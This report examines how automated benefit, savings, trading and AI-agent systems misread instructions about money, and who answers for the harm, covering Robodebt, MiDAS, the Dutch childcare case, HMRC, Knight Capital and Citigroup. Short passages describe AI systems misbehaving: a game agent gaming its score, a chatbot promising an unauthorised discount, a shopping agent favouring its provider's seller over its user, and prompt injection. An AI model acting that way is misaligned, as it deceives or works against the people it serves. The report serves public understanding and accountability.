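# When Automated Systems Misread Instructions About Money: The Harm and Who Answers for It

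## What does it mean for an automated system to misread an instruction about money?

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or transactions. Governments use such systems to assess benefit claims and work out who owes money back. Lenders use them to score credit applicants, and trading firms use them to place orders. People have also recently begun to let assistants built on large language models shop and pay bills for them. A system misreads an instruction when it acts on an interpretation of a rule, data field, goal or request that differs from what the law or the responsible person meant. Software can run exactly as its programmers wrote it and still stop the wrong family's benefit or empty an account just before rent is due.

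### How the systems are built

The oldest kind of automated system follows written rules. Programmers turn a statute or company policy into code, condition by condition. This can involve a lot of law. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, includes a coded version of French family benefits that covers 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. It is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

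Developers create a trained model by having software fit a pattern to past records, rather than by writing the rule themselves. For instance, a credit-scoring model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from the records of earlier borrowers.

The newest kind is the AI agent, a system built on a language model that takes a goal in plain words and carries out steps towards it, such as searching, buying or transferring money. Muse, a personal agent that Meta announced in September 2026, works through a browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system called Sentinel allows an action that Muse proposes, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval.

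In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) sorts financial automation into much the same three generations and argues that they differ mainly in scope, with earlier systems automating a narrow rule or a single prediction and agents increasingly running a whole sequence of steps. In practice, these kinds of system overlap. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a US state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules, work that programmers would once have done by hand. Many organisations also add human review, in which a person checks the system's decision before or after it takes effect and can change it.

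### Where a misreading enters

Suppose a household has $4,000 in its checking account and $2,500 of rent and bills due within the week. One member tells a savings app or an AI agent, "Move my spare cash into savings." The system could misread this instruction at four points, each leading to a different mistake.

A programmer may have coded a legal rule wrongly. Suppose the law lets each person put up to $7,000 a year into tax-free savings across all their accounts, but the code applies the limit to each account separately. The user has already paid $6,500 into an account elsewhere this year. The system moves $1,500 into a new one without detecting a problem, which leaves the user $1,000 over the limit with a tax bill to come. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), an early legal study of automated government decisions, Citron argued that programmers routinely change the substance of rules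 when they translate them into code, and so make policy without meaning to or having the authority. The error can be as small as a missed exception. French law lifts the income cap on family benefits for single-child families in overseas territories, and *Catala* records that OpenFisca, the software behind an existing benefits simulator, had missed this until the researchers reported it.

Testing does not reliably catch such errors, because two of them can cancel each other out. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax program written for Alice, who has her father Bob as a dependant. The statute allows $2,000 for her and $2,000 for him. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, but it passes because the total is still the correct $4,000. Fixing only the double count would cut the exemption to $2,000 and make the tax wrong.

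A data field can also measure something other than what the system assumes. In the household's case, the bank might supply an "available" figure that includes a $500 overdraft facility. If the app treats the facility as cash, $500 of the household's "savings" is borrowed money. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Indian mutual funds, where a field named "growth" may hold either the new money flowing into a category of funds or the change in that category's total assets. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake when it treated yearly income as if people had earned it evenly across every fortnight.

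A recent British case shows how this can happen even when officials understand the data. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to UK residents and wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad. It matched its records against Home Office travel data, which show that someone intended to travel, not necessarily that they left. HMRC knew of this limit, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). In a 2024 pilot, its staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that claimants still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped that check from the start of the process when it scaled up in August 2025, and opened 23,794 enquiries. The auditors estimated that 38% of cases in that rollout were ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out after HMRC brought a payroll check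 back. One affected family never flew because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, but their booking stayed on record, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

The problem may instead come from the target the system is given. A proxy goal is a measurable target that developers give a system in place of what its owner wants. The household wants to be better off, but that is hard to measure, so the app's developers might tune it to maximise the dollars it moves into savings each month. Moving rent money into savings raises that total just as well as moving spare money does, and an overdraft fee does not lower it. The standard example comes from a boat-racing computer game. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) retell how an agent trained on the game scored more points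 by crashing repeatedly into objects than by finishing the course.

Hello Digit, a US savings app, is close to a real version of the household's story. Its algorithm analysed customers' checking accounts and decided when and how much to transfer. In August 2022 the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, fined the company $2.7 million after finding that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts. The company had advertised that it could "safely identify money you don't need", according to the regulator's order as quoted in NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action*. The regulator's announcement called the algorithm faulty without specifying the fault, so the case could fit under data fields as easily as under proxy goals. It does show that a prediction of "money you don't need" can be wrong often enough to bring in complaints every day.

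Finally, an instruction may be underspecified, meaning that it omits a detail on which the right action depends. "Move my spare cash into savings" omits several. Cash might count as spare once this week's bills are paid, or only above some reserve for emergencies. "Savings" might or might not include a one-year deposit that pays more interest but locks the money in. The user might want a single transfer or recurring ones.

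A question can look complete and still have the same defect. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" For 2023, the answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company or $62.87 billion for the segment that holds its main apps, and the company's filing supports both. Yadav and colleagues call it "frame collapse" when an underspecified question is answered under one interpretation without establishing or stating that interpretation.

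People who act for others have always had to interpret instructions that leave details out. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that the law gives a human agent implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. Someone told to send a document by overnight mail, for example, may choose the courier. An AI agent could stop and ask, but Gabriel and colleagues point out that asking too many questions defeats the purpose of having an assistant, while asking too few invites expensive mistakes.

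### What falls outside the term

Money can also go to the wrong place without any misreading. In fraud, a person lies to obtain a payment. In hacking, an intruder takes control of the account or the software. A planted instruction, or prompt injection, is text that an attacker puts where an agent will read it, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows it as though it came from the user. An invented fact, or hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the system's sources. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) lists the risks that worried US banks in autumn 2026. It separates agents that exceed a spending limit or change a payee from prompt injection, impersonation and account takeover.

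The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. A stronger password won't stop a system from misreading the word "spare". Checking an answer against its source data can catch an invented number, but Yadav and colleagues observe that it won't catch a real number that answers a different question.

Still, some cases are hard to classify. A planted instruction works because the agent mistakes a stranger's text for its user's, so it is a misreading that someone caused on purpose. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and in 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the promise. Riedl and Desai class this as an errant tool, meaning software that goes beyond what its user wanted, though the discount could equally be called an invented fact. They also describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450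 and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. This would look like a misreading to the buyer, but the agent would be correctly following someone else's instruction.

The legal violation can differ from the technical fault. In the Hello Digit case, the CFPB charged the company with deception because it had guaranteed no overdrafts and promised to pay for any that occurred, then broke both promises.

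### Why the stakes are higher with money

A transfer takes effect at once, whereas a wrong answer on a screen does no harm until somebody relies on it. Undoing a transfer usually requires the cooperation of a bank, a payee or a government office. If the household's agent puts $3,000 into a one-year deposit, the rent payment fails long before anyone sorts out the misunderstanding. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), Bank of America is working with companies that supply agents to avoid cases in which customers cannot trace the money an agent has moved.

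An automated system also repeats its mistake in every matching case from the day it goes live, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule gets some files wrong until a colleague notices. One correction to the code fixes every later decision, but it does not return money already taken.

The people affected often need the money right away. Hello Digit sold its service to people who had trouble saving. NAFCU notes that the company's internal policy was to refund no more than two overdrafts per customer, and that it refused refunds to customers who had disconnected their accounts because of an overdraft. HMRC suspended Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, before the family could reply. Of the enquiries into claims it later confirmed as eligible, HMRC had completed 76% by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, so some families were still waiting for a final answer in the new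 year. The National Audit Office found that by April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each.

A simple product gives the scale of the harm:

total harm = number of cases × error rate × average loss

Suppose a savings app makes one transfer a week for each of 200,000 customers, 1% of the transfers take money the customer needed for a bill, and each mistake costs the customer $30 in fees. The harm is 200,000 × 0.01 × $30 = $60,000 a week, or about $3.1 million a year. An app with ten times the customers and a tenth of the error rate would do the same damage, so we can't judge the harm from a low error rate without knowing how many people use the system.

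With real figures, each term in the calculation needs care. The error rate depends on what counts as a case. HMRC's errors affected about 14,000 families, which is 59% of its 23,794 enquiries but about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families that receive Child Benefit. Either rate works if it is multiplied by the matching number of cases. The average loss hides differences between customers, because a $30 fee that is a nuisance to one can be a week's food to another. Complaints are a poor substitute for an error count. Hello Digit received nearly 70,000 requests for overdraft refunds from 2017 onwards, which would come to $2.1 million at an assumed $30 each, but some requests may have been unfounded and some customers presumably never asked. The calculation also leaves out whatever the system saves, which was an estimated £60 million for the same HMRC rollout.

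The harm from AI agents with access to bank accounts cannot yet be totalled with any confidence. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* cautions that the October 2026 reports about agents acting on their own do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

### Who may have to answer

When a human agent with a $100 limit spends $150, the agent may have to pay the difference. Riedl and Desai use this example to explain why limits on authority have force in law. Software has no money and fears no penalty, so the $50 has to come from a person or an organisation. The candidates are:

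- The user, who gives the instruction and sets the agent's scope of authority, meaning what it may do, including limits on amount, payee and purpose. Users can also answer for faults they had no means of seeing. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) notes that the law often holds individual taxpayers responsible for errors in the software they used to file.
- The provider, which builds and supplies the AI model or agent.
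- The deployer, which puts the system to use on customers, claimants or markets. Hello Digit ran its own algorithm on its own customers and so was provider and deployer at once.
- The bank, which holds the account and carries out the payment. It may have to refund an unauthorised transfer, a payment that the law treats as made without the account holder's permission, although JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo have written terms under which a customer authorises whatever his or her agent does.
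- The merchant, which takes the order and may have to honour or reverse it. Air Canada was both merchant and deployer.
- The public official who approves a government system or a change to it.

That official cannot always be found. HMRC never appointed a single senior owner for its Child Benefit checks, and operational staff decided to drop the upfront payroll check. They did so because the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were unavailable, and HMRC judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them.

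## How did welfare systems claim debts that people did not owe?

Most benefits depend on facts that change, such as last fortnight's wages or the country a family lives in. Claimants report those facts, and the agency later compares the reports with records that another body keeps for its own purposes. The two may differ because the claimant hid something, or only because they measure different things. Between 2013 and 2025, agencies in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the United Kingdom claimed debts or stopped benefits because of a mismatch alone, and left claimants to show what had happened. In the Netherlands, the tax authority did comparable damage by combining a risk score with a harsh repayment rule.

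### Robodebt

"Robodebt" is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government, known in law as the Commonwealth, ran between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Centrelink, the agency that pays social security, set many payments by the income a person reported for each fortnight. The tax office recorded income by the year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a judgment approving a class-action settlement, sets out how the system dealt with the difference:

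1. It took the person's employment income from the tax office's records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the period under review (26 for a full year) to get an assumed fortnightly income.
3. It compared the assumed income with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the comparison pointed to an overpayment, the Commonwealth claimed the amount as a debt.

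Take a woman who has no work for nine months, claims benefit throughout and truthfully reports an income of zero. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$12,000 in the last three months of the year. Averaging gives:

A$12,000 ÷ 26 = A$461.54 a fortnight

The system therefore assumes that she earned A$461.54 in every fortnight of her unemployment. The size of the false debt depends on the income test, which varied with the benefit and the year. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The assumed income would cut it by (A$461.54 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$180.77 a fortnight. Nine months is 19.5 fortnights, so the Commonwealth would demand:

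A$180.77 × 19.5 = A$3,525

She owes nothing. The yearly total and the division were correct, but the benefit depends on when she earned the money. She made about A$1,846 a fortnight while she was working, and drew no benefit then. Averaging moves A$9,000 of those wages into the months when she earned nothing. For someone on the same wage all year, the average matches the real figure and the method does no harm. But the court observed that many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent work, and that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem.

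During the case, the Commonwealth admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaged tax data. The court made a fairly narrow declaration that a debt decision was invalid if the payment depended on fortnightly income, the Commonwealth relied solely on averaged tax data, and it had no other evidence that the person had earned at a steady rate. Some of the people affected may have been overpaid at some point, but the Commonwealth's only evidence of this was an average.

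According to the court, the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. (Other accounts give a total of A$1.73 billion.) It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Nearly nine in ten therefore paid something towards a debt that had no legal basis, so payment is poor evidence that a person owed the money.

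Many people paid because Robodebt left it to them to prove the debt was wrong. Centrelink had matched data before Robodebt, but its caseworkers checked the information and contacted the claimant or the employer to clear up discrepancies before pursuing a debt, according to *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, the University of Queensland's summary of research by its business school. Robodebt dropped those checks, so anyone who disputed the figure had to find old bank statements or get payslips from former employers. The woman in the example could do this if she had one employer and it was still in business, but someone who had worked shifts at five cafés several years earlier might not be able to. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) concludes that for many people the debts were effectively impossible to contest.

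The debt letters made this worse because they did not explain how the system had calculated the debt, warn that the figure could be wrong, or give the telephone number of the compliance helpline. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some recipients could not respond at all because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Centrelink was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people from the scheme or give them more help. It marked their files for this purpose, but staff applied the markers inconsistently and the markers often lapsed.

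Hundreds of people wrote to the Federal Court of Australia to object to the settlement, and their letters are some of the most direct evidence of the harm. The court's summary of its judgment mentions financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being labelled "welfare cheats". One mother wrote that her son had killed himself after the Commonwealth demanded payment of a debt that she said he did not owe. The court recorded these accounts but did not rule on the cause of each death or illness.

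The scheme's faults were known while it was running. Tribunal members struck down averaged debts in many individual appeals, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued it for almost three more years. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging.

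### MiDAS

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a thirty-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on fraud-detection software in welfare.

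MiDAS also averaged income, but over a shorter period, spreading a claimant's earnings for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Suppose a man earns $1,000 a week for eight weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. MiDAS divides $8,000 by 13 and gets about $615 a week, so his truthful report of no earnings looks like a false statement. The records were also incomplete, because the agency had not converted its old data accurately and MiDAS did not take in more recent paper documents.

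Robodebt treated a mismatch as an overpayment, while MiDAS treated it as fraud, which is a finding about intent. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched six years of records, so many of these people had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them. If a claimant failed to answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud without anyone considering whether the claimant had meant to deceive. Gilman takes much of this from a 2019 federal appeals court opinion that in places quotes the claimants' complaint, so part of it is one side's account.

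Benefits then stopped immediately. The agency demanded repayment in letters that did not give the facts behind the finding, and it sent many of them to the wrong address or never sent them. Claimants had thirty days to appeal, but most learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency charged more than 40,000 people with fraud in this way. It demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest, so $5,000 in benefits could become a bill for $20,000. Many people faced bills of between $10,000 and $50,000. To collect, the state seized tax refunds and took money from wages. Its income from penalties rose from $3 million a year to $69 million.

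A later review of more than 22,000 of the fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong. Gilman attributes the review to the agency in one passage, but elsewhere quotes the appeals court, which credits the state's Auditor General. Some of the claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have received too much through an honest mistake, which MiDAS could not distinguish from a lie.

The false findings put "fraud" on some claimants' background checks, which made it hard for them to find work. Others lost their homes, and there were suicide attempts. The state brought criminal charges against some of the accused and later dropped them in 186 cases. The number of bankruptcies is uncertain. Gilman gives "more than a thousand" in one place and over 11,000 in another, citing press coverage for both. Any count would include some people who would have gone bankrupt anyway.

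### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands, parents can get state help with childcare costs, which can cover up to 90% for low-income households. The tax authority's enforcement went wrong in two ways. A risk-scoring model influenced which parents came under suspicion, and an all-or-nothing repayment rule determined how much those parents lost.

The tax authority adopted the automated system in 2013. Gilman writes that its algorithm associated low income and ethnic minority background with a higher risk of fraud, and used second nationality as a data point. By one estimate she cites, people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to come under suspicion. A risk score directs investigators towards some families and away from others, without showing that anyone owes money. If officials find small errors in most files they open, the families they investigate most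 will therefore appear to be the worst offenders.

Under the repayment rule, a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays €9,000 of it, and the parents can document all but €300. Under a proportionate rule they would repay 90% of the missing amount, or €270, but under the all-or-nothing rule they must repay €9,000. An official applying the rule by hand would reach the same figure as software.

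The repayment rule and the model that selected families for investigation made each other's harm worse. If the rule had been proportionate, the selected families would still have faced discriminatory and unpleasant investigations, but mostly small bills. Random selection would have spread the damage more evenly across the population, but the rule would still have ruined parents over minor gaps in their paperwork. Together, the rule and the model led to demands for repayment and fines, often of thousands of euros, against as many as 30,000 parents, most of them accused because of administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting.

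Dutch parents also had to prove their innocence, and they had less information to do it with than the Australians. They could not find out why the authority suspected them or which document was missing from their file, and their challenges took a long time. Gilman records deepening poverty, suicides and the placement of more than 1,600 children in foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

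### Child Benefit and the missing journeys home

All three failures were already public when HMRC scaled up its Child Benefit checks in August 2025. The pilot had worked reasonably well, but HMRC made three changes before the rollout, including dropping the upfront payroll check.

HMRC also looked further back for absences from the UK in the rollout, checking the previous five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC did not plan this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. A longer window catches more old trips with missing records. It also made HMRC more likely to question claims for children who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

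The travel data had gaps that the payroll check might have covered. The data included only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew home to Dublin and drove across the border. Some records were wrong. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported that HMRC told one father it had no record of his return from a five-day family trip to Vienna in 2023, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow. GB News' *HMRC warning* describes a childminder who lost her benefit over a trip to Spain although she had no passport.

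Third, HMRC changed the form. The pilot's form had 14 questions, but HMRC now sent everyone whose recorded trip was to a European Economic Area country a 14-page letter with 73 questions, which it had not tested. HMRC cannot say how many people received this letter, but believes they were the majority. Claimants had a month to reply. They had to provide three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a medical summary from their doctor and return tickets, which people who never travelled did not have. If a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

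HMRC backdated the payments it restored, so for most eligible families the loss was temporary. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension would leave it about £360 short until the backdated payment arrived.

The latest official count comes from a letter that HMRC's chief executive sent to a parliamentary committee in September 2026. By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases, confirming about 14,400 claimants as eligible and finding about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants, or 90%, were eligible.

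Other sources give different totals. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants, which appears to leave out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after belated payroll checks. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that HMRC told MPs in January 2026 it had restored payments to about 17,000 people, almost three-quarters of those affected. HMRC's later table shows only 13,100 confirmed as eligible by that month. Some of the 17,000 may have had their payments restored before HMRC finished with their cases, but the published figures do not show whether this happened.

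Even the figure of 14,400 is uncertain. In autumn 2025 HMRC began to accept confirmation by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks it likely that this lowered the standard of evidence. Some people who had moved abroad may therefore have been wrongly confirmed as eligible. Conversely, the ineligible group can include people who were entitled to the benefit but never answered the letter. That group has already fallen from 9,600 to 9,300 since March, as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider.

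This second problem affects any system that treats silence as an admission. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 demands, 600 of them wrong, and a third of the people wrongly accused never reply. The agency will correct 400 cases and record the other 200 as confirmed. Its figures will show an error rate of 40% when the real rate is 60%. People who are ill, have moved house or cannot read the letter are the least able to reply, so the agency will count their cases as successes.

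### How much of this was software error?

Software bugs caused fewer of the false debts than the word "Robodebt" suggests. Most of the false demands would have gone out even if engineers had fixed every bug before launch. The bugs included badly converted data in MiDAS and a data-matching error that produced the five-year window in the UK. Robodebt could also count one job as two when the tax office and Centrelink spelled an employer's name differently.

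A careful clerk with the same records, told to divide yearly income by 26 and bill people for the difference, would have produced the same false debt of A$3,525 for the woman in the earlier example. Robodebt accurately carried out a policy that had no legal basis. In the Dutch case, a clerk could also have applied the repayment rule to the letter, with the same ruinous result, and the software's particular role was to help choose the victims.

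In Michigan, the averaging and the bad data were technical faults, but someone also had to decide that an unanswered questionnaire proves fraud, and MiDAS applied that decision as designed. A clerk could at least have noticed that the claimant had not logged in for three years.

The UK case is the hardest to classify. HMRC says the law gives it discretion to suspend Child Benefit when there appears to be a question over eligibility, and the National Audit Office criticised HMRC's management, not the legality of its actions. The data matching mostly worked as specified. The Home Office had told HMRC in advance that travel data could only be a starting point for enquiries, but HMRC's staff then removed the step that would have put that advice into practice.

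The schemes also differed in which human checks they lost. In Australia, caseworkers stopped verifying matches before demands went out. Michigan went furthest, with nobody taking part in the fraud findings for almost two years. HMRC kept its staff but removed the payroll evidence they needed to recognise when not to act. The Dutch scandal did not depend on a lost check in the same way, because even a conscientious official reviewing a file would have had to apply the repayment rule.

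### What the agencies said in their defence

The Australian government defended Robodebt by arguing that overpayments were real and large. By one estimate, more than 860,000 people owed an average of A$1,400 from 2010 to 2013, or about A$1.2 billion in total, and the government hoped to recover A$2.3 billion through the scheme. The argument had some merit. The class action included about 202,000 people whose debts Centrelink had assessed from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence rather than by averaging, and the judge thought their claims would probably fail. But these cases weaken the defence of averaging, because they show that Centrelink could establish debts properly when it had the right documents. The scheme also lost money. Murray and colleagues put its net cost at about A$565 million, and that was before the government agreed to a further settlement of A$548.5 million, which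 a judge approved in June 2026, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

Michigan's agency could cite rising fraud findings and penalty income as signs of success, but both figures also rise when the software accuses innocent people. Its managers mostly resisted criticism. When administrative judges hearing the appeals complained about the evidence, which one called "laughable", the managers complained to the official who oversaw the judges. Gilman writes that the growing number of cases was enough to alert the agency by 2014. It stopped the automated findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press.

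Dutch officials hid information about how the system worked and misled Parliament. A parliamentary investigation later traced their attitude to an assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. The assumption was badly wrong, but it implied that a harsh rule and a rough method of selection would catch mostly guilty people. The authority's procedure also made the error hard to discover, because parents who could not see the case against them could not easily disprove it.

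HMRC has the best defence of the four. Its checks found thousands of ineligible claims and were far more accurate than Michigan's. 39% of its closed cases turned out to be ineligible, whereas only 7% of the MiDAS findings under review were really fraud. HMRC began to correct the process within two to four weeks of seeing the problems. Before the rollout, it had also weighed the burden on eligible families against the alternative of asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, and judged the burden small. That judgement assumed modest paperwork and is hard to reconcile with 73 questions and no payments in the meantime.

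HMRC also told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because its staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October 2025, and its staff no longer checked payroll records before opening them. HMRC's statement may well be accurate, since a person who suspends a payment because a name is on a list has formally made a decision. But that person has added little to the information already in the list.

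Another part of the defence was that complaints and compensation stayed low. The complaint figures covered all of HMRC's Child Benefit checks, so they would not have quickly shown a problem in one of them. Telephone calls were a better signal. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from people affected by the rollout, almost one for every enquiry.

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it restored the upfront payroll check, added ferry and rail records, and gave people a month to reply before it suspended payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of them ineligible. The sample is small and the early closures may not be typical, but so far HMRC appears to find ineligible claims at least as reliably when it contacts people before stopping their payments.

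## What happens when a trading or pricing system follows the wrong instruction or goal?

A trading system can do its damage before anyone knows which program is at fault, whereas benefit agencies went on sending false demands for months or years. A US mutual fund company in 2010, Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 each sent wrong or badly incomplete orders to the market, and each episode was over within about 45 minutes. A wrong goal usually does harm more slowly and is harder to notice, because each trade or price can look reasonable on its own.

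### Old code on the eighth server

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its servers ran code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how this happened.

The fault lay in an order router, a program that takes a customer's order and sends it to exchanges in smaller pieces. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was complete. The error built up over nine years:

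1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody did.

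When the market opened on 1 August, the flag marked orders for the new programme on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending pieces of orders that Knight had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

Knight had received 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades from them, in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. The loss was more than $460 million:

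$460 million ÷ 45 minutes = about $10.2 million a minute

This is an average over the time the router was malfunctioning. Part of the loss presumably came later, when Knight got rid of the shares. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones, because in 37 stocks Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

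Knight had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and nothing linked the limit to the router.

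The staff then made the problem worse. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out.

### Citigroup's 58 million units

At Knight the customers' orders were correct and the software mishandled them. At Citigroup the software carried out a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022 a trader at the bank's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order screen allowed the trader to set the size of the sale either in dollars or as a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40:

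58,000,000 × $7,684.40 = about $446 billion

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) against the firm puts the basket at $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader did check the size. One field on the screen should have shown the basket's value by multiplying the units by the previous day's index price. But the price feed was down and the program used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

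A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large UK financial firms, counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, unlike the soft blocks that made up the rest. One soft block, on the basket's total value, might have exposed the mistake, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. A final box correctly gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

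The controls that did work removed most of the basket in stages:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders that were too large | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

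The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the basket but 24 times what the trader had intended. The trader had chosen a selling method that spreads orders over the day, which helped limit the amount sold. A broad European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

The trader found the mistake about ten minutes after sending the order. The team that normally watched such trades was on scheduled leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders, and spent part of the time phoning other trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that orders had been suspended. That team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled everything.

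In 2013, Citigroup's New York desk put a hard block on the total value of a basket. The London desk had none, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped the whole order. Eleven days after the incident, the firm added a block at $4 billion. This would stop a repeat of the same error, but it is 69 times the size of the intended trade. A trader who typed one extra zero in the correct field would create a $580 million basket, which would go through unless another control stopped it.

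### An order with no price limit

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated it in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. According to their report, as quoted by TraderPlanet, a mutual fund group began at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, and the group was selling them to protect the value of shares it already held. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, citing the New York Times, names the seller as Waddell & Reed.

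The seller chose to use an algorithm rather than hire an intermediary or enter the orders by hand. The algorithm's target was to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

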